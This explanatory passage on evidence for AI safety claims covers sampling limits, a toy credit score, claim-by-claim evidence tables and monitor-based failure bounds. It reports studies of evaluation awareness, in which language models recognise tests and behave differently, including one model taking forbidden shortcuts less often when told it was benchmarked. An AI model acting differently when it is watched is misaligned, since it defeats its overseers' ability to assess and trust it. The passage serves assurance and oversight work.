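Levy and Perl warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so let an unsafe system pass certification. The spike planted in the toy score affects one debt in 5,000, so the lender needs to test about 15,000 random applicants for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the spike appeared only at one exact income and one exact debt, both in whole euros up to 100,000, the lender would need about 30 billion applicants, though a solver could still find the spike from the weights.

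Conditions can also change after the test. The lender might test its score on loans from years when few people lost their jobs, then use it in a recession. The monotonicity proof would still hold, but the score might be less accurate than it was in the test. Even testing on three million past applicants would not solve this, because the new applicants come from a different population. The lender would have to track defaults on new loans and set a default rate at which it stops using the score.

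### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also weak evidence about a system that behaves differently in tests than in use. The toy score receives only an income and a debt, so the same inputs produce the same score in both. A large language model, however, may notice signs that a scenario is artificial. Researchers call this ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness.

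*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to complete a task or measure performance. For a random pair of one test and one real record, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, these results do not show how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether doing so changes their behaviour.

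Anthropic has tried to measure how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers used interpretability tools on records of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the records, they linked signs of evaluation awareness inside the model to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

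Other experiments disagree about the direction:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results very tentative.
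- Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar cases from real coding work. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.
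- A study by Knecht and others found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are in a test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Hsu and Arnesen's study suggests why the direction varies. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they apparently took the warnings for an attack. A model's belief about what the test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. However, the test cases were only approximately matched with real ones, and six models are too few for a general rule.

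An assessor therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score. Test scores can still help compare models, because OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But they are poor evidence for a specific failure rate, such as one in a million. According to Ivanov, evaluation awareness was so strong in Claude Opus 4.6 that the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not properly assess the model's alignment.

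More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with personal details removed, while another model simulates the replies of any tools. Inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the simulation, and newer models are better at spotting them. An assessor with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal values so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and others did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. This is a good reason to give assessors access to the weights even when they cannot prove anything from them.

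### Dividing the claims for the credit score

Each claim about the toy score needs its own mix of evidence. The deployment checks in the table come from the longer list of assumptions about the deployed system.

| Claim | Proof from the weights | Deployment check | Test before use | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher income never lowers the score | Both income paths have positive signs | The proved weights are loaded; income and debt are not swapped | Pairs of applications sent through the whole system | Repeat applicants whose score fell after a pay rise |
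| The score stays between 0 and 200 | Proved for incomes and debts from 0 to 100 | Software rejects other values | Entries just inside and outside the limits | Number of rejected entries |
| Changes of less than 1 in the figures never flip an automatic decision | Slope bound of 4.05 | Scores within 4.05 points of the cut-off go to an officer | Share of past applicants who would go to an officer | Whether officers can keep up |
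| The rules express good lending policy | None | The policy is the current version | Officers' rankings, past repayments and deliberately bad scores | Review when the law or the policy changes |
| The score predicts repayment | None | Data fields mean the same as in training | Past loans the network has not seen, including results for small groups | Defaults, including on a random sample of loans below the cut-off |
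| Officers correct wrong scores | None | Officers have the power to overrule | Planted errors | How often officers overrule, and whether they are right |

The first three claims concern the function the network computes, so the proof supplies most of the evidence for them. The other three concern borrowers, officers and the lender's aims. Further proofs about the weights would not support those claims or justify a smaller sample of past loans.

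The claim about repayment is the most important for both the lender and its customers, and it takes the longest to check. A borrower may default in the last year of a five-year loan, so tests before release must use loans that the lender granted years ago. Early missed payments give a faster but less complete signal.

### Dividing the claims for a language model

Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose language model as an assistant that answers customers' questions and prepares payments.

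| Claim | Proof from the weights | Deployment check | Test before use | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks dangerous requests | At most for a small classifier, near particular wordings | Every message passes through the filter | New wordings from red-teamers | A random sample of messages the filter let through |
| No payment happens without the customer's confirmation | None, but a proof about the payment code may be possible | The assistant has no other way to pay | Attempts to get around the confirmation | Payments compared with confirmations |
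| Answers are correct | None | The assistant has the current terms and prices | A random sample of real questions, marked by staff | Complaints and a fresh sample each month |
| The assistant stays within its task | None | Minimal access rights and isolation | Tests with impossible tasks; auditing agents | Logs of every action |
| Customers notice wrong answers | None | Sources appear next to each answer | A trial with planted errors | Corrections by customers |
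| The model has no hidden objective | None | None that settles it | May reveal an objective, but cannot rule one out | The same limit applies |

The only entry in the proof column concerns a separate, much smaller network. Proof works better for ordinary code, such as the payment software, so the bank should enforce as many of its strict requirements as possible in the code around the model and use tests for the rest.

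Monitoring gives evidence about real use, but it depends on recognising failures. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of cases where the assistant goes beyond its task. If it raises no alerts in three million independent uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.8 · 3,000,000), or 1.25 in a million. The bank can measure the 80 per cent only on kinds of failure it already knows about, so the bound does not cover other kinds. The count also restarts when the developer replaces the model, because uses of the old version are not a sample of the new one's behaviour.
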